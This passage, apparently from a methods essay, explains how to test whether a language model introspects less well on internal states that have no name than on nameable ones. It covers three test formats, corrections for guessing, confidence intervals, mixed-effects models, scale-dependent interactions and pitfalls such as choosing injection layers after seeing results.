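- A-B-X: the model says whether a third state matches the first or the second. Each state serves as X with 25 partners from its own group, in both orders.

In the description format, the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, including the claim to have detected something, as in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

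Another 1,000 trials per format contain no injection. They show which words the model falls back on and which positions it prefers.

Finally, the evaluator tests 40 random directions in the same way, to learn how well a model can do just by noticing a disturbance. This seems to depend on the task. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, models almost never located random directions. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), the base version of OLMo 3 32B picked the altered sentence out of nine in 89.6% of trials. Half of the injections were random directions, so the model must have located at least 79% of those even if it never missed a concept. Unlike the earlier study, this one didn't allow the answer "none", and it altered every word of a sentence instead of a single token.

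Rubin and colleagues also trained a probe on an untrained OLMo network. The probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Localising the sentence may therefore require little more than a trace that any such network carries forward. The A-B-X format requires more, because the model has to tell one state from another.

### From scores to an interaction

The raw scores aren't comparable, since a guess is right 10% of the time in two formats and 50% of the time in the third. If p is the accuracy and g is the accuracy of guessing, the corrected score is

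k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

This is 0 for a model that guesses and 100% for one that is always right.

| Format | Chance | Nameable | Unnamed | Nameable, corrected | Unnamed, corrected | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 10% | 64% | 37% | 60.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Localisation | 10% | 55% | 51% | 50.0 | 45.6 | 4.4 |
| A-B-X | 50% | 78% | 75% | 56.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 |

The random directions have corrected scores of 1 to 4 in all three formats, so the model does much better on the unnamed states than on arbitrary disturbances.

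The 30-point gap in description is not yet a measure of how much the missing words matter, because part of it may come from states that are harder to report in any format. The evaluator therefore subtracts the average gap in the two wordless formats:

30.0 − (4.4 + 6.0)/2 = 24.8 points

Statisticians call this difference between differences an interaction. Here, the unnamed states' disadvantage is about 25 points larger with description than with the wordless formats.

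It would be a mistake to test each gap separately and conclude that they differ because only one is statistically significant. Suppose the gaps were 12 points in description and 8 in localisation, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first would be significant, but the two differ by just 4 points. The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found that, of 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex, 111 had inferred the difference from separate tests on females and males.

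### How uncertain the result is

Some states are easier to report than others, whatever their group. Suppose the true accuracy in localisation varies between states with a standard deviation σ of 20 percentage points. With n states per group and k trials per state, the standard error of the gap between the groups is

SE = √(2(σ² + p(1 − p)/k)/n) = √(2(0.04 + 0.005)/40) = 0.047

or 4.7 points. The raw gap in localisation is 4 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 13. The test therefore shows neither that the gap exists nor that it doesn't.

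An evaluator who treated all 2,000 trials in each group as independent would get a standard error of only 1.6 points. The same 4-point gap would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero and look like evidence of a naming bias. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) describes ignoring the variation between test items as a widespread problem in psychology.

Adding trials hardly helps because it reduces only the second term in the formula, which is already small. The last column of the table gives the gap that a test would find statistically significant 80% of the time, about 2.8 standard errors.

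| States per group | Trials per state | Standard error | Gap found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 4.7 points | 13 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4.6 points | 13 points |
| 80 | 25 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 80 | 50 | 3.4 points | 9 points |
| 440 | 50 | 1.4 points | 4 points |

The first and third designs use the same number of trials, but the one with more states is clearly better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of ordinary language model tests the same way, into a part from the choice of questions and a part from variation among repeated answers. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) describes the corresponding limit in psychology, where an experiment with too few stimuli may lack statistical power even with an infinite number of participants.

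However, testing many badly chosen states would only give a precise wrong answer. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticizes papers that recommend dozens or hundreds of stimuli for paying little attention to how researchers should choose them.

To estimate the interaction, the evaluator subtracts the average of each state's two wordless scores from its corrected description score. These differences average 7.0 points for the nameable states and −17.8 for the unnamed ones, so the interaction is again 24.8 points. If the standard deviation within each group is 20 points, the standard error is 20 × √(2/40) = 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from 16 to 34. Subtracting within each state removes the variation that the formats share. Miller recommends the same step for comparing two models on the same questions.

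A mixed-effects model can use every trial without first averaging them. It estimates the overall effects of group and format while allowing each state to differ from its group:

P(correct) = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η))

η = b₀ + b₁U + b₂D + b₃UD + s + tD

U is 1 for unnamed states and 0 for nameable ones, and D is 1 for description and 0 for the wordless formats. The evaluator can let b₀ differ between localisation and A-B-X. The term s is how easy a particular state is in general, and t is how much easier or harder it is in description. Leaving out t would make the interaction, b₃, look more certain than it is. In the notation of lme4, the software that Brysbaert and Stevens use, the core of the model is "correct ~ group * format + (format | state)", and the evaluator has to add the correction for guessing.

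*Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* addresses experiments like this one, where each condition has its own items. The simplest such model assumes that items vary equally in both conditions. Unnamed states may vary more than nameable ones, so the evaluator should check this assumption.

If eight of the unnamed features all respond to the ends of lists, they provide less evidence than eight unrelated features would. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) handles related questions by adding one random effect for the cluster and another for the question within it. Miller found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage.

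### Does the interaction depend on the scale?

An interaction can disappear when the researcher measures the same results on another scale. This can happen when one group is ahead throughout and only the size of its lead changes. Geoff Loftus explained the problem in 1978, and *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) discusses it.

Suppose the corrected scores were 95 and 90 in localisation and 60 and 42 in description. The gaps would be 5 and 18 points, an apparent interaction of 13 points. But on the log-odds scale, ln(k/(1 − k)), both gaps are about 0.7, so the interaction disappears. Localisation was so easy that both scores were near the maximum, where a real difference produces only a small gap in points.

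In the main example, the log-odds gaps are 1.25 in description, 0.18 in localisation and 0.24 in A-B-X. The description gap is about 1.0 larger than the other two, so the interaction doesn't depend on the choice of scale. This is partly because all the scores are far from 0 and 100. The evaluator should keep them there by adjusting the difficulty of each format in a pilot study.

*Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* reports a possible real case of the problem. Patients had more trouble with emotional faces than with other face tasks. The gap was 0.22 standard deviations on most tasks but only 0.06 on very easy ones, although the evidence that the tasks' ease made the gap smaller was weak.

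The formats should also be equally good at separating easy states from hard ones. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* compares two memory tasks by multiplying the variance of each task's scores by their reliability. An evaluator can calculate the same product for the nameable states in each format. If it were much larger for description, a larger gap in that format could simply mean that description was the more sensitive test.

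### Reading the pattern

The evaluator also looks at the scores in each format and at the wrong answers, because the size of the interaction isn't enough to identify the cause.

| Description | Localisation | A-B-X | Further sign | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap | Gap | A probe reads both groups equally well | Missing access |
| Gap | No gap | No gap, both groups well above chance | Wrong words differ between states | Missing words |
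| Gap | No gap | Both groups near chance | The same wrong names for every state | Guessing |
| Any result | Mostly "none", when allowed | Any result | The right answer leads in the middle layers' logits | Suppression |
| No gap | No gap | No gap | Both groups well above chance | No bias large enough to find |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Both groups fail | Test too hard to show anything |

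A non-significant result is not enough to show that there is no gap. The evaluator should choose a margin beforehand, such as 10 points, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) used a related method, a non-inferiority test, to check whether small models form worse internal states from a description when they fail to name the object. Phi-3-mini passed the test with several margins. For SmolLM2, the planned analysis found a significant deficit, but the result was not robust.

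The invented results fit the second row best. The model tells unnamed states apart about as well as nameable ones but describes them much worse. When the listener has practised with this model's answers, the corrected score rises from 30 to 52 for unnamed states, but only from 60 to 64 for nameable ones. So the model often uses the same word for the same state, even if the word doesn't fit, as the nearest-word explanation predicts. Missing words explain most of the gap in description. But the average gap in the wordless formats is 5.2 points, with an interval from about −4 to 14, so the test can't rule out that the model also has somewhat less access to the unnamed states.

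Models sometimes fail to produce a word they can recognise. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. The models failed 21 times in a row on 15–29% of the English items. Among the failures with a clear result on a four-option test, they recognised about 11 words for every one they didn't. However, when the researchers replaced the right word with a decoy that nearly fitted the definition, the models chose the decoy in 28–41% of cases. The models could therefore answer some of the recognition questions correctly by working out which option fitted best.

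The A-B-X format needs a similar check. The evaluator can replace X with a different state that is close to A. If the model still picks A almost as often, it recognises the general kind of state but not A specifically.

Three patterns leave two readings open:

- A gap in every format may mean that the model has less access to unnamed states or that the unnamed states are weaker in a way the matching missed. Repeating the test at several strengths can help to separate these.
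- A gap in description and A-B-X, but not in localisation, may mean that the model can't tell unnamed states apart or that it solves A-B-X by comparing names. The test with blends of two named states can separate these.
- A signal in the middle layers that is missing from the answer may mean that training blocks a finished answer, or that later layers correct a premature one.

Lederman and Mahowald found the last pattern in both Qwen and Llama. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. Injections lowered the ratio on ordinary questions whose answer was "no", so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase. If a different prompt or weaker refusals raised d′, suppression would be the better interpretation.

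### Mistakes that would spoil the test

If the unnamed states are weaker than the nameable ones, they will score lower in all three formats, and the model will appear to lack access to them. To check for this, the evaluator can plot each state's score against its effect on behaviour. If both groups lie along the same curve, the difference in strength explains the gap. Giving all the vectors the same length isn't enough to equalise their strength. Rubin and colleagues warn that injections of the same relative size may not disrupt a model equally at different stages of its training, and the same could be true of different states.

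A grader that rewards familiar words is more dangerous, because it produces a gap only in description, just as missing words would. The best descriptions people can write of the unnamed states can also be used to test the grader. If human listeners can pick the right cards from these descriptions but an automatic grader can't, the grader is at fault. Another check is to rewrite the model's answers about nameable states in rarer words with the same meaning. If the grader doesn't favor familiar words, the scores should hardly change.

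Choosing the injection layer after seeing the results can create a gap from noise. If an evaluator tried 20 independent settings with no true gap and a standard error of 4.7 points, the largest gap in favour of nameable states would average about 9 points. A gap selected this way tends to shrink in new states and to vary erratically between neighbouring layers. Settings can also have large real effects. In the study by Rubin and colleagues, who state that they chose their main setting after examining the results, moving the injection from layer 6 to layer 0 raised accuracy from 37.7% to 89.6%. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids part of the problem by choosing the layer and strength on separate words and texts. For a test of naming bias, those separate items would also have to include unnamed states.

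Dropping states because the model failed on them also distorts the comparison. With a standard deviation of about 20 points between states, removing the worst 10 of 40 nameable states would raise that group's average by about 9 points, twice the gap in localisation. Two signs of this mistake are unequal numbers of remaining states and scores that fall when the evaluator retests those states. Removing garbled answers can have the same effect. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from answers that made sense, which suited their question, but if unnamed states lead to more garbled answers than nameable ones, the same rule would leave out some of the failures. The evaluator should report the share of garbled answers in each group and repeat the analysis counting them as wrong.

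Scores also change on a retest when the evaluator keeps only the failures. Xia and colleagues gave their models 20 more attempts, without any hint, at the English words the models had failed to produce, and the models produced 11.2% of those words. An evaluator who studies only the unnamed states that a model missed should therefore retest those states before comparing them with anything else.
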